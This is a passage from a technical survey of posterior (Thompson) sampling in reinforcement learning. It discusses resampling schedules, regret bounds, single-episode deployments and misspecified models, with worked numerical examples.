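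The method seems to work because an agent on a long chain needs both a random choice of head and enough time to follow it through. The agent that picked a new head at every step had the same variety of heads but did not stick with any of them. The voting agent avoided this random switching, but it never followed a head that disagreed with the majority, and only a minority may vote for an unexplored direction.

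The agent will explore the next unexplored step if just one head overestimates the value of that step. As that head keeps learning, its high estimate spreads back along the chain to the start, and the agent goes to that step when the program next picks that head. No head has to start with the policy "always go right", which would be exponentially unlikely on a long chain.

The evidence is clear for these chains but narrow. Osband and colleagues designed them to require deep exploration and describe them as toy problems. There were also only three runs per length. Success depended somewhat on how the agent's position was encoded for the network. With a different encoding, two of ten runs failed to learn the best policy within 2,000 episodes.

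The same paper reports results on 49 Atari games, but these do not show how much the holding period matters, because no agent in that comparison picked a new head at every step. The paper compared bootstrapped DQN with an ordinary DQN that usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally a random one, so the two agents differed in the number of heads as well as in how they explored. Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average, with roughly similar peak performance. Many Atari games give small rewards on the way to large ones, which makes long unrewarded detours less necessary. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where such detours matter, bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but did not learn properly from that success. The ordinary DQN had found no reward after 200 million frames.

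### Why one draw per episode works

Strens proposed drawing one hypothesis per trial as a practical method, without a guarantee. Osband, Van Roy and Russo gave a guarantee for Markov decision processes in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) and named the method posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL).

The proof uses the fact that, given everything the agent has seen, the true hypothesis and the hypothesis the agent draws from the posterior have the same distribution. The best reward achievable under the truth therefore has the same expected value as the best reward achievable under the draw, though the two may differ in any particular case.

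An episode's regret is the best reward achievable under the truth minus what the agent actually earns. In expectation, the proof can replace the first quantity with the best reward achievable under the draw:

expected regret = expected (reward predicted by the draw − reward earned by following it).

This removes the true best policy, which the agent doesn't know, from the calculation. On the chain, every draw predicts a reward of 1. In the first episode, the agent has a 50% chance of earning 1, so its expected regret is 0.5. After that, the prediction is always right and the regret is zero.

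In general, a drawn hypothesis can reduce the agent's reward only if it wrongly predicts what happens in the states the agent visits, and visiting those states produces the data that correct the predictions. The calculation requires the agent to follow the drawn policy for the whole period the prediction covers. An every-step agent on the chain also draws a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1, but after one move it abandons the policy that would earn that reward.

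Let L be the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. The expected regret is then at most a constant times

L × S × √(A × T × log(SAT)).

Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of T. If the agent works four times as long, the bound on total regret roughly doubles, so the bound on regret per step roughly halves.

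The formula is more informative about this growth than about the actual size of the loss. Osband, Van Roy and Russo tested PSRL on RiverSwim, a chain of six states with a current running left. Swimming left always works and leads to a small reward, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger one. For 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, the formula gives about 58,000 before its constant factor, although the regret cannot exceed 10,000 because the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1. In the simulations, PSRL's regret was about 69. UCRL2, which acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the data still allow, had a regret of about 1,260.

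The bound is also an average over worlds drawn from the prior, so the agent may do much worse in some of them. But Osband, Van Roy and Russo show that regret per step still tends to zero for any set of worlds with positive prior probability. Their theorem holds for any prior, provided that the true world is drawn from it, so it does not cover a prior that leaves out the truth.

### Tasks without episodes

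Many agents work continuously, without being reset to a starting state. In some such tasks, no resampling schedule can help. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes an agent whose first action leads permanently to "heaven", where the reward is 1 at every step, or to "hell", where it is always 0. If the agent can't tell which action leads where, its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2, whatever method it uses.

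Regret bounds for continuing tasks therefore assume that mistakes are reversible. A common assumption is that the world is *weakly communicating*. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, except for any states that it eventually leaves for good whatever policy it follows.

Osband and Van Roy list three difficulties with the obvious schedule for a continuing task, which is to redraw every h steps for a fixed h. If h is shorter than the best policy needs to take effect, the agent may never learn that policy. If h is much longer, the agent wastes time following a draw after the data have improved. And each change of policy may lose some reward, because the new policy starts from wherever the old one left the agent. If each change loses c, redrawing every h steps loses c × T/h over T steps, or c/h per step however long the agent works.

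Lengthening the holding period over time solves the third problem. An agent that redraws every 100 steps makes 1,000 draws over 100,000 steps. If its first holding period is one step and each later one is twice as long as the one before, it makes only 17.

For tasks with a natural cycle, such as a day in the running of a power plant, Osband and Van Roy suggest treating each cycle as an episode. If the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, they suggest an episode length proportional to 1/(1 − γ).

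#### A mistake in an early proof

Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2015) proposed Lazy PSRL, a version of PSRL for continuing tasks in which the data determine when the agent redraws. Osband and Van Roy found a mistake in the proof of its regret bound. The proof relies on the truth and the draw having the same expected value at the moment of drawing. But regret adds up over steps, so a draw that lasts 1,000 steps counts a thousand times as much as one that lasts a single step. If how long a draw lasts depends on both the truth and the draw, the longest-lasting draws are not a fair sample, and the two averages can differ once they are weighted by duration.

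Their counterexample has one state and one action. The action pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal prior probability. The agent redraws once it has earned a reward, and otherwise only after 1,000 steps. If the truth is 1 and it draws 0, the mistake lasts one step, because the first reward triggers a redraw. If the truth is 0 and it draws 1, the mistake lasts all 1,000 steps. Each case has probability 1/4, so the difference between the truth and the draw, added up over 1,000 steps, averages

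1/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 1,000 = −249.75.

The proof requires it to be zero. (Osband and Van Roy print the result with the opposite sign, which doesn't affect their argument. A rule that redraws after the first payment of 0 would produce +249.75, and the same proof would then understate the regret.)

The bound may still be true, and Osband and Van Roy recommend treating it as a conjecture. The difficulty applies to any schedule that depends on how well the draw performs, including one that redraws when the evidence contradicts the draw.

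#### Stretches that grow

Ouyang, Nayyar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, proved a bound for a schedule that does depend on the data. Their agent, called TSDE, draws a hypothesis and follows its best policy until one of two things happens:

- the current stretch is one step longer than the previous one;
- for some action in some state, the number of times the agent has taken it has more than doubled since the draw.

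The first rule avoids the mistake in the earlier proof. When the agent draws a model, it knows the length of the previous stretch, and the new stretch can be at most one step longer. So the proof can use this known limit in place of the actual length, which depends on both the true model and the drawn one. This adds at most one unit of regret per draw.

The second rule stops the draw from becoming too outdated by ensuring that, for every action in every state, the agent already had at least half of its present experience when it drew the hypothesis. The first rule alone would give about 450 draws in 100,000 steps. The second adds more, but the total never exceeds √(2SAT log T).

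Ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most a constant times H × S × √(AT). H is an upper limit on the *span*, which measures how much the starting state can affect the agent's long-run total reward under the best policy. The agent doesn't need to know H or T to follow the schedule.

Ouyang and colleagues also ran 500 simulations of 100,000 steps, on RiverSwim and on randomly generated worlds. TSDE had lower regret than Lazy PSRL on both. Both algorithms redraw when a visit count doubles, but only TSDE also limits how fast the stretches grow, so the results suggest that this limit helps the agent learn as well as helping with the proof.

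Another agent in the simulations redrew its model whenever it returned to a chosen state, much as Strens's agent did in the maze. On RiverSwim, it did slightly better than TSDE when that state was the leftmost one, but much worse when it was the third. Returning to a particular state can be a good time to redraw, but a designer who doesn't know the world may choose the wrong state.

#### Redrawing at random

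TSDE has to count how often the agent has taken each action in each state. This is impractical for an agent that sees camera images, because it may never encounter exactly the same state twice. Continuing PSRL, introduced in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (Xu, Dong and Van Roy, 2022), replaces the counts with a random rule. Before each step, the agent draws a new hypothesis with probability 1 − γ and otherwise keeps its current one, so it holds each draw for 1/(1 − γ) steps on average.

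The agent uses the same γ as a discount factor when it computes the best policy for its draw. The probability that the draw is still in force k steps later is γᵏ. The total reward the agent can expect before the next redraw is therefore

(reward now) + γ × (reward one step later) + γ² × (reward two steps later) + …,

which is exactly the discounted total that its policy maximises. The agent plans as far ahead as it can expect to keep the plan. The length of a stretch also does not depend on the truth or the draw, which makes the proof simpler than the one for TSDE.

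Xu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as TSDE's, also for weakly communicating worlds, but with the span replaced by τ, a limit on how long the agent needs to estimate a policy's average reward accurately. To achieve this bound, the designer sets 1 − γ = √(SA/T). With six states and two actions, the agent then holds each draw for an average of about 29 steps in a task of 10,000 steps and about 91 in one of 100,000. If γ stays fixed as T grows, their analysis no longer shows that regret per step goes to zero. A designer who doesn't know T can raise γ each time the elapsed time doubles.

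Suppose the agent on the ten-step chain draws at the start of each episode and redraws with probability 0.1 before each later move. Half of all redraws return the same end, so the agent continues in the same direction with probability 0.95 at each of the nine later moves. It reaches an end in 0.95⁹, or 63%, of episodes. This is worse than holding the draw for all ten steps, but far better than the every-step agent's 0.2%. The designer also doesn't have to know exactly where each episode begins and ends.

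In 50 simulations on RiverSwim without resets, Continuing PSRL did about as well as TSDE and much better than a schedule that doubled the length of each stretch. Xu and colleagues also added random redraws to bootstrapped DQN, with γ = 0.99, and tested it on a version of RiverSwim with pixel-like inputs. Its regret grew more and more slowly, while that of an ordinary DQN grew at a constant rate. As with the Atari games, this test does not isolate the effect of the schedule, because the ordinary DQN had no heads to choose from.

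#### One draw per effective horizon

The guarantees so far apply to worlds with a limited number of states. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) allows any countable set of hypotheses, including ones in which the next observation depends on the whole history. Its agent holds each draw for one effective horizon, the smallest number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry less than a fraction ε of the total discounted weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, this horizon is 459 steps for ε = 0.01 and 688 steps for ε = 0.001. The agent lowers ε towards zero over time, so it gradually holds each draw for longer.

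Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's discounted reward and the best achievable tends to zero. This holds in every world on the agent's list, not just on average over the prior. The proof gives no rate of convergence, and they think a rate is probably impossible for such a broad class of worlds.

They also warn against reading too much into the result. Once an agent falls into a trap it cannot escape, all its actions are equally bad and therefore count as optimal. An agent with this guarantee even has to explore every trap, in case one contains something valuable. To show that regret per step also tends to zero, they assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes and that its effective horizon grows more slowly than the time elapsed.

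The table compares the four schedules, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Schedule | When the agent redraws | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRL | At the start of each episode | Regret of order L × S × √(AT), averaged over the prior | Episodes of known length, with resets |
| TSDE | When the stretch outgrows the last one or a visit count doubles | Regret of order H × S × √(AT), averaged over the prior | Weakly communicating world, span at most H |
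| Continuing PSRL | With probability 1 − γ at each step | Regret of order τ × S × √(AT), averaged over the prior | Weakly communicating world, averaging time at most τ, γ matched to T |
| Leike and colleagues | After each effective horizon | Expected shortfall tends to zero in every listed world, at no known rate | The true world is on a countable list |

The first three bounds have the same form, so they give little reason to prefer one schedule to another, and the choice depends more on the task. PSRL suits tasks with natural restarts, TSDE suits small worlds where the agent can count its visits, and Continuing PSRL suits large worlds where it can't.

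### When redrawing at every step works

In a bandit problem, each action is a complete experiment, so an episode is one step long. Sampling at every step is then the same as sampling once per episode, and holding a draw for longer only delays the use of new data.

Posterior sampling can still perform badly in such problems, however long the agent holds each draw. Leike and colleagues give an example with n + 1 actions. The first is a safe action whose reward is always slightly less than 1. One of the others gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0. Under every hypothesis, some other action is better than the safe one, so a sampling agent never takes the safe one. It tries about n/2 actions before it finds the best. Suppose n = 100, the safe action gives 0.99 and the agent has 100 steps. Compared with always taking the best action, always taking the safe one loses 1 point in total, while sampling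 loses about 50.

Redrawing also does less harm as the agent becomes more certain. Suppose the agent on the ten-step chain has a posterior of 0.99 for the correct end. An agent that redraws at every step walks straight there in about 90% of episodes (0.99¹⁰), compared with 99% for an agent that holds its draw. The every-step agent still fails to do this about ten times as often, because it has ten chances to draw the wrong end.

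In linear-quadratic control, redrawing at every step has a proven regret bound even though actions have lasting effects. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the agent's action, plus noise, and the penalty depends on the squares of the state and action. Keeping a temperature near its target is a simple example. Abeille and Lazaric (2018) proved that regret in one-dimensional systems of this kind grows roughly with the square root of time, even when the agent updates its policy at every step. Frequent redrawing suits these systems better than the chain because every step provides information about the same few unknown numbers, and a small change in those numbers usually requires only a small change in the action.

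Ortega and Braun proved that the actions of their every-step agent converge to those of the best policy. Leike and colleagues point out that the proof needs a finite list of hypotheses and two strong assumptions, roughly that the agent can keep learning no matter what it has done and that the hypotheses are sufficiently alike. Convergence alone may be of little use. In the chain under the first prior, an every-step agent eventually learns where the reward is, but with N = 20 it needs half a million episodes.

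Holding a draw has its own drawback, which Leike and colleagues illustrate with a path that might open at some unknown time. The agent can earn half a point per step by staying where it is, but to test the path it has to take two unrewarded steps in a row. Suppose the path never opens, but the agent draws a hypothesis under which it is already open. After the first step, the agent would do best to turn back, but if it holds its draw, it takes the second step anyway. Since it can never rule out that the path will open later, it repeats this mistake infinitely often, although more and more rarely.

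An every-step agent would redraw after the first step. If its posterior probability that the path is open is w, it continues with probability w and otherwise turns back. As w approaches zero, it almost always turns back, so its expected loss from that position also approaches zero. Leike and colleagues therefore expect that redrawing at every step could achieve a stronger form of optimality, given strong assumptions about discounting, but they have not proved it. The every-step agent also tests the path less often, completing both steps from the starting position with probability w², compared with w for the agent that holds its draw. With w = 0.1, that is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10. If the path has opened, the every-step agent will usually take much longer to find out.

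### Language-model agents

A language model can carry out the same procedure in words. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) uses language models to implement PSRL explicitly. The models maintain a written account of the agent's beliefs, draw a hypothesis that fits it, and choose the actions that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Earlier designs mostly relied on a model to explore sensibly on its own. Arumugam and Griffiths report that their agent did considerably better on language tasks that require careful exploration.

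The result supports combining an explicit draw with a language model, but it comes from comparing whole agent designs, so it does not measure the effect of how long the agent holds each draw. A direct test would run the same agent twice, once with a new draw at every step and once with a new draw for each episode, on tasks where the agent must take several uninformative steps before it learns anything.

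## Deciding when to give up a wrong hypothesis

An agent that samples its model once can keep updating its posterior, but the updates never change its actions. How much this hurts its performance depends on how soon evidence arrives, how many attempts the agent gets, and whether any of its hypotheses is true.

### The cost of a permanent draw

When an agent gives A probability 0.7 and B probability 0.3, and the first of its 100 steps reveals which is true, the draw-once agent averages 58 points, the every-step agent 99.58 and the Bayes-optimal policy 99.7. After a wrong first draw, the draw-once agent loses points at every step while the every-step agent loses them only on the first, so the gap between their averages grows with the length of the deployment and would be about 420 points over 1,000 steps.

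Drawing too early causes as much of the loss as keeping the draw. An agent that acts on A for one step and draws only after the revealing observation can keep that draw for good and still average 99.7 points. When the evidence is weaker, the agent needs to wait longer. Suppose that after each step the agent receives a report that identifies the true hypothesis 80% of the time, whatever the agent does. A draw is right with probability 0.58 at the start, 0.71 after one report, 0.91 after five, and 0.98 after ten. An agent that acts on the more likely hypothesis for ten steps, then draws once and keeps the draw, averages at least 94 points. So a designer who needs an agent to stick to one hypothesis can get most of the benefit of redrawing by delaying the draw, provided the evidence arrives without the agent having to look for it.

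### Deployments with a single attempt

The regret bounds for posterior sampling spread the loss from early mistakes over many episodes. In *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization*, Lee, Hou and colleagues (2020) consider robots that get only one episode, such as a vehicle that has to pass a group of pedestrians without knowing where each is heading.

A path that forks left or right several times illustrates the difficulty. One endpoint holds a pot of gold worth 100 points, and each of the others holds a tiger, which loses the agent 10 points. The gold is equally likely to be at any endpoint. Before setting out, the agent can give up 0.1 points to learn exactly where it is.

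An agent that samples a hypothesis never looks first to get this information. Under each hypothesis, the gold is at a definite endpoint, so the agent's best policy is to walk straight there, and looking would waste 0.1 points. With three forks there are eight endpoints, and the agent's one attempt earns an average of 100/8 − 10 × 7/8 = 3.75 points. The Bayes-optimal policy looks first and earns 99.9. Looking would be worthwhile even if it deducted up to 96.25 points. With four forks, the sampling agent's average falls to about −3.

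Redrawing at every fork doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing on the way and looking isn't the best action under any hypothesis it could draw. If the agent returns to the same tree, it benefits from redrawing between episodes. Lee and colleagues calculate that an agent that redraws before each episode makes (N − 1)/2 mistakes on average before it finds the gold among N endpoints. The table applies their formula to eight endpoints and also includes an agent that never redraws.

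| Agent | Average over one episode | Average total over 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Looks first | 99.9 | 9,999.9 |
| Redraws before each episode | 3.75 | 9,615 |
| Draws once | 3.75 | 375 |

Over 100 episodes, redrawing recovers most of what the agent loses by never looking, but in a single episode it recovers nothing, and the two sampling agents perform equally badly.

Lee and colleagues still solve each hypothesis separately, building one expert policy for each. They combine the experts' recommendations according to the posterior and train a neural network to adjust the result. The network trains on the whole problem, including the uncertainty, so it can learn to gather information before it acts. In one test, a robot had to find which of ten places in a maze was the active goal. It could take noisy measurements of its distance to that goal, and it lost 50 points for each wrong place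 it reached. The experts' combined recommendations never include a measurement, so the researchers strengthened this baseline by having the robot measure at random half the time. This version averaged 409.5 points. A hand-tuned version that measured only during the first 150 of 750 steps averaged 416.3 and succeeded in 96.3% of episodes. The trained correction averaged 465.7 and succeeded in every episode.

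In another test, the robot had to reach the next room through one of four doors, each open with probability one half. It lost 1 point for checking the doors and 10 for crashing into one. The trained robot drove up to the wall, where its sensor was most accurate, checked once or twice and went through the nearest open door. These experiments compare the correction with a blend of experts, not with a single draw, so they measure how much a policy loses by never giving up points for information, a defect that single draws share.

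### Repeating the same mistake

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) examines agents that train on a limited set of situations and then have to act in a new one. In its simplest test, an agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to guess its label. The agent loses one point for each wrong guess and has to keep guessing for the same picture until it guesses correctly, which ends the episode.

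The researchers trained a deep Q-network on this task. It learned the right label for each training picture, so training did not teach it what to do after a wrong guess. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label at every step. Two variants did better on new pictures, although all three performed equally well on the training pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried labels in order from most to least likely.

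To see the size of the effect, suppose three labels have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the episode stops after 20 guesses if the agent hasn't found the right one.

| Rule | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Tries the labels in order of probability | 0.40 |
| Redraws from the updated posterior after each guess | 0.62 |
| Repeats the likeliest label | 6.0 |
| Draws one label and repeats it | 9.2 |

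The every-step agent loses little here because each wrong guess removes a label from its posterior. An agent with no memory of its guesses cannot rule out labels this way. Ghosh and colleagues show that its best option is to pick labels at random, in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities.

Ghosh and colleagues generalise the example with what they call an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Here, the agent cannot see which hypothesis is true. Each imagined episode starts with a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's posterior and runs under that hypothesis, without revealing it to the agent. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the agent's prior is correct, a policy's average reward over these imagined episodes equals its expected reward in the real deployment.

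In the game, chance picks one hypothesis for the whole episode, and the agent doesn't see which. A draw-once agent independently draws its own hypothesis and then plays as if it were certain to be the right one. The best policy instead uses what happens during the episode to work out which hypothesis chance picked.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal under one hypothesis, or even under many but not all of them, can do arbitrarily worse than the Bayes-optimal policy. The Bayes-optimal policy may also take actions that are not optimal under any hypothesis. In the tree example, looking first was such an action.

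The zookeeper example has the same structure. A robot has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. In every training zoo the map is better, because the robot has learned to read those maps perfectly. In a new zoo, peeking is better if the robot reads new maps correctly less than 95% of the time, but following the map still looks better under every hypothesis about how to read it.

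When an agent has only a single test episode, Ghosh and colleagues prefer methods that keep short-term losses low over Thompson sampling, which accepts such losses to do well eventually. Their own method trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives substantial probability to any action that at least one of the four favours. They tested the method on four computer games with program-generated levels, using 200 levels for training and new ones for testing. It clearly outscored PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in three of the games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the random policy it had started from. The new method avoided this. A mixture of separately trained policies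 also beat PPO but scored lower than the full method, so both the variety of policies and the penalty seem to matter.

### Redrawing on surprise

The schedules in the previous section mostly set when an agent redraws without considering how well its current hypothesis is predicting. *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* (Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues, 2014) describes a rule that takes this into account. The agent starts with a hypothesis drawn from its prior. After each observation, it keeps that hypothesis with a probability equal to the likelihood, which is the probability the hypothesis gave to the observation. Otherwise it draws again from the updated posterior. The agent therefore always keeps a hypothesis that predicted the observation with certainty and always drops one that ruled it out.

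The held hypothesis still has the same distribution as a fresh draw from the posterior. Write p(h) for the posterior before the observation, L(h) for the likelihood and Z for the sum of p(h) × L(h) over all hypotheses, so that Bayes' rule gives the new posterior as p′(h) = p(h) × L(h) ÷ Z. Suppose the held hypothesis has distribution p beforehand. Then:

1. The agent held h and keeps it with probability p(h) × L(h) = Z × p′(h).
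2. The agent gives up whatever it held with probability 1 − Z, and then draws h with probability p′(h).
3. The total probability of holding h is Z × p′(h) + (1 − Z) × p′(h) = p′(h).

The first draw comes from the prior, so the result holds after every later observation as well.

Suppose 100 people watch the courier's bridge, half of them holding "good bridge" and half "bad bridge". The bridge is clear on the first morning, which raises the posterior for "good bridge" to 0.8. Someone who held "good bridge" keeps it with probability 0.8 and otherwise redraws, so she holds it afterwards with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Someone who held "bad bridge" redraws with probability 0.8 and then draws "good bridge" with probability 0.8, so she switches with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The average of 0.96 and 0.64 is 0.8, which equals the posterior, as proved. If all 100 had redrawn, the expected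 split would also have been 80 to 20, but nobody's new hypothesis would have depended on her old one.

#### Evidence from children and adults

This difference makes it possible to test the rule on people. Vul and colleagues (2014) describe many tasks in which people's average judgments match the Bayesian posterior, but individual answers range over all the possibilities, each appearing roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. People would produce this pattern whether they redrew every time or only when surprised, so an experimenter has to follow the same person from one guess to the next to tell which they are doing.

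*Win-Stay, Lose-Sample* reports experiments of this kind in which preschool children and adults had to work out what causes what, updating their beliefs with each new piece of evidence. Some causes always had the same effect, and others worked only some of the time. The behaviour of both age groups was consistent with the researchers' rule.

The finding makes the rule a plausible account of how people approximate Bayesian reasoning with little effort, since they only need to check their current hypothesis until it fails. But the rule could fit the data even if people don't use it, because repeating an answer out of habit or to avoid seeming inconsistent would produce some of the same dependence between guesses. The experiments also provide no direct evidence on whether the rule is good for an agent whose hypothesis determines what it sees.

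#### When the hypothesis determines the evidence

The people at the window see the same traffic whatever they believe, but what the courier sees depends on her hypothesis, because she takes the bridge if she holds "good bridge" and the tunnel if she holds "bad bridge". If she finds the bridge clear, she must have held "good bridge" that morning, and she now holds it with probability 0.96. Its posterior is 0.8, but nobody who held "bad bridge" saw the clear bridge, so there is no second group to bring the average down to 0.8. After a slow bridge, she holds "good bridge" with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, although its posterior is 0.2. After a morning in the tunnel, which gives her no evidence about the bridge, she holds "bad bridge" with probability 0.75, although its posterior is 0.5. The proof therefore doesn't apply to an agent that acts on its draw. Such an agent holds on to its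 current hypothesis with a higher probability than the posterior warrants.

This stickiness sometimes helps. On the chain in the previous section, both hypotheses predict every position in the middle with certainty, so an agent that follows this rule walks straight to one end and redraws only if it finds no reward there. It loses half a reward on average, like the agent that redraws once per episode, and its designer doesn't have to know the chain's length.

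In other settings, the rule makes the agent resample at almost every step, because an observation with many possible values has a low probability under every hypothesis. If the agent also sees the roll of a fair die, for instance, it keeps its hypothesis at most one time in six, even though the roll is irrelevant to which hypothesis is true. A simple fix is to divide every likelihood by the largest one, so that an agent holding the hypothesis that best predicts the observation always keeps it. The proof still works, because it only requires the probability of keeping h to be proportional to L(h).

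The repair has a serious drawback for the courier. Both of her hypotheses give the tunnel a 50% chance of being clear, so after dividing by the largest likelihood, she keeps "bad bridge" with probability 1. Once she draws that hypothesis, she never crosses the bridge again. Under the original rule, she redraws on half of the mornings she takes the tunnel and eventually tries the bridge, but only because that rule also reacts to observations that carry no information. An agent that redraws only when it sees evidence against its hypothesis can keep a false one forever if acting on it never produces such evidence.

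### When every hypothesis is wrong

In the cases so far, one of the agent's hypotheses was true. When the agent's model is misspecified, none of them is, and redrawing from an updated posterior no longer guarantees that the agent ends up doing the right thing. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes this problem for an every-step agent with two hypotheses and two actions.

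Let hypothesis A recommend action 1 and hypothesis B recommend action 2. Each action pays a random reward that varies around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 1, and each hypothesis makes its own claim about those averages. The analysis follows the log odds of A, the logarithm of A's posterior probability divided by B's. Each reward shifts the log odds up or down. The average shift, or push towards A, when the agent takes a given action is

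½ × [(true average − B's prediction)² − (true average − A's prediction)²].

The push is positive if A's prediction for that action is closer to the truth, and negative if B's is. The signs of the two pushes determine the agent's long-run behaviour.

In the *self-confirming* regime, action 1 pushes the posterior towards hypothesis A, under which action 1 is best, and action 2 pushes it towards hypothesis B, under which action 2 is best. Early luck determines which hypothesis the posterior eventually settles on, and the agent then repeats the action that is best under it forever.

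In the *uniform-dominance* regime, both actions move the posterior towards the same hypothesis. The posterior converges on that hypothesis from any prior that gives it some weight.

In the *self-defeating* regime, action 1 pushes the posterior towards B and action 2 pushes it towards A. The more the agent relies on a hypothesis, the more evidence it collects against that hypothesis. The posterior therefore never settles, and the agent keeps switching between the two actions however much data it collects.

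#### What each regime costs

Dai and colleagues illustrate the regimes with 300 simulated runs of 500 steps each. The three regimes differ only in the true average rewards. In all of them, A predicts average rewards of 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2, and B predicts the reverse. The table gives the long-run loss per step compared with always taking the better action, which is action 1 in each case. Dai and colleagues do not analyse a draw-once agent, so the last column is an inference from their set-up, assuming that both hypotheses start with probability 0.5.

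| Regime | True averages | Push towards A | Loss, every-step agent | Loss, draw-once agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 0.6 and 0.2 | +1.2 and −0.4 | 0 or 0.4 | 0 or 0.4, average 0.2 |
| Uniform dominance | 0.7 and −0.7 | +1.4 and +1.4 | 0 | 0 or 1.4, average 0.7 |
| Self-defeating | −0.2 and −0.6 | −0.4 and +1.2 | 0.1 | 0 or 0.4, average 0.2 |

In the self-confirming regime, the two agents end up in the same position, each repeating one action for good. The every-step agent has the better chance of repeating the right one. If the two pushes were equally strong, its chance would be one half by symmetry, and here the push against A is the weaker one. (Dai and colleagues give two different expressions for this chance. Their proof supports the one that depends on the starting posterior. The other, which works out at 0.25 here, is the posterior probability of A at which the two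 pushes balance.)

Redrawing helps most under uniform dominance, where the every-step agent learns which hypothesis fits better and the draw-once agent can't act on that information. Dai and colleagues list the long-run regret in this regime as zero, but the better-fitting hypothesis doesn't always recommend the better action, and when it doesn't, the regret isn't zero. Suppose the true average rewards of actions 1 and 2 are 0.8 and 1.0. Hypothesis A predicts 1.0 and 0.8, and hypothesis B predicts 0 and 2. A is closer to the truth for both actions, so the posterior settles on A. But A recommends action 1, so the agent loses an average of 0.2 at every step.

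In the self-defeating regime, Dai and colleagues express the loss in terms of the long-run share of steps on which the agent takes action 1. The log odds don't drift in the long run, so the pushes from the two actions must cancel out. If the share is s, then −0.4 × s + 1.2 × (1 − s) = 0, which gives s = 0.75. The agent takes the worse action on a quarter of its steps and loses 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 per step. The same calculation applies whether the agent holds each draw for ten steps or a thousand, but not if it never redraws. A longer holding period makes the swings between the two actions slower without changing the average loss.

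The every-step agent does better than one that draws once in this example, but it can do worse, because the pushes depend on prediction errors and not on which action has the higher average reward. Suppose A predicts 1 and 0 for actions 1 and 2, B predicts 0 and 2, and the true averages are 0.4 and 0.5. The pushes are then −0.1 and +1, so the every-step agent takes the worse action, action 1, about 91% of the time. An agent that draws once from an even prior has only a 50% chance of picking it.

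#### A firm that misjudges its customers

Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a monopolist that sets a price, observes demand and updates its beliefs. The firm is wrong about how strongly demand falls as the price rises. It is also unsure about the overall level of demand, for which it has a high and a low hypothesis. It would set a higher price under the high hypothesis than under the low one.

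Suppose the firm believes that raising the price by one unit loses one customer. Its high hypothesis is that demand equals 12 minus the price, and its low hypothesis is that demand equals 8 minus the price. Revenue is price times demand, so the price that maximizes revenue is 6 under the high hypothesis and 4 under the low one.

Suppose customers are really twice as sensitive to price as the firm believes, and true demand averages 15 minus twice the price. At a price of 6, the firm sells 3 units on average. The high hypothesis predicted 6 and the low one 2, so the evidence favours the low hypothesis, under which the best price is 4. At that price the firm sells 7 units. The predictions were 8 and 4, so the evidence now favours the high hypothesis, and the firm keeps switching between the two prices for ever. Because the evidence is equally strong in each direction, the firm charges each price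 half the time. It earns 18 at the high price and 28 at the low one, for an average of 23. A firm that draws once from an even prior also averages 23 across possible draws, but it earns either 18 or 28 permanently. Its long-run income is therefore a gamble, while sampling at every step makes income fairly predictable over a long period.

Now suppose customers are only half as sensitive to price as the firm believes, and true demand averages 7.5 minus half the price. At a price of 6, the firm sells 4.5 units, which is closer to the 6 predicted by the high hypothesis than to the 2 predicted by the low one. At a price of 4, it sells 5.5 units, which is closer to the low hypothesis's prediction of 4 than to the high one's 8. Whichever price the firm tries for long enough seems right. The firm earns 27 if it settles on the high price and 22 if it settles on the low one, and at the low price, more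 sales data will only make it more confident in the low hypothesis.

Dai and colleagues stress that the signs of the pushes depend on the world and the list of hypotheses, not on the rule for choosing actions. The pushes are the same under any rule that gives every action some chance of being taken. The rule does affect how often the agent takes each action and, in the self-confirming regime, which hypothesis is likely to win.

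#### Longer lists of hypotheses

With more than two hypotheses, the regimes can combine. The evidence may eliminate a third hypothesis while the agent keeps switching between the other two. Dai and colleagues show that endless switching among *all* the hypotheses requires some mixture of actions whose pushes cancel in every direction. If the pushes were random and symmetric around zero, such a mixture would exist with probability 2^(1 − m) for m hypotheses, which is 1 in 2 for two hypotheses and 1 in 512 for ten. An agent with a long list will therefore usually end up with one hypothesis or a small group. But real lists are not random, since designers tend to give their hypotheses similar flaws, as the firm did when it assumed the same slope in both.

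### Testing a hypothesis on its own

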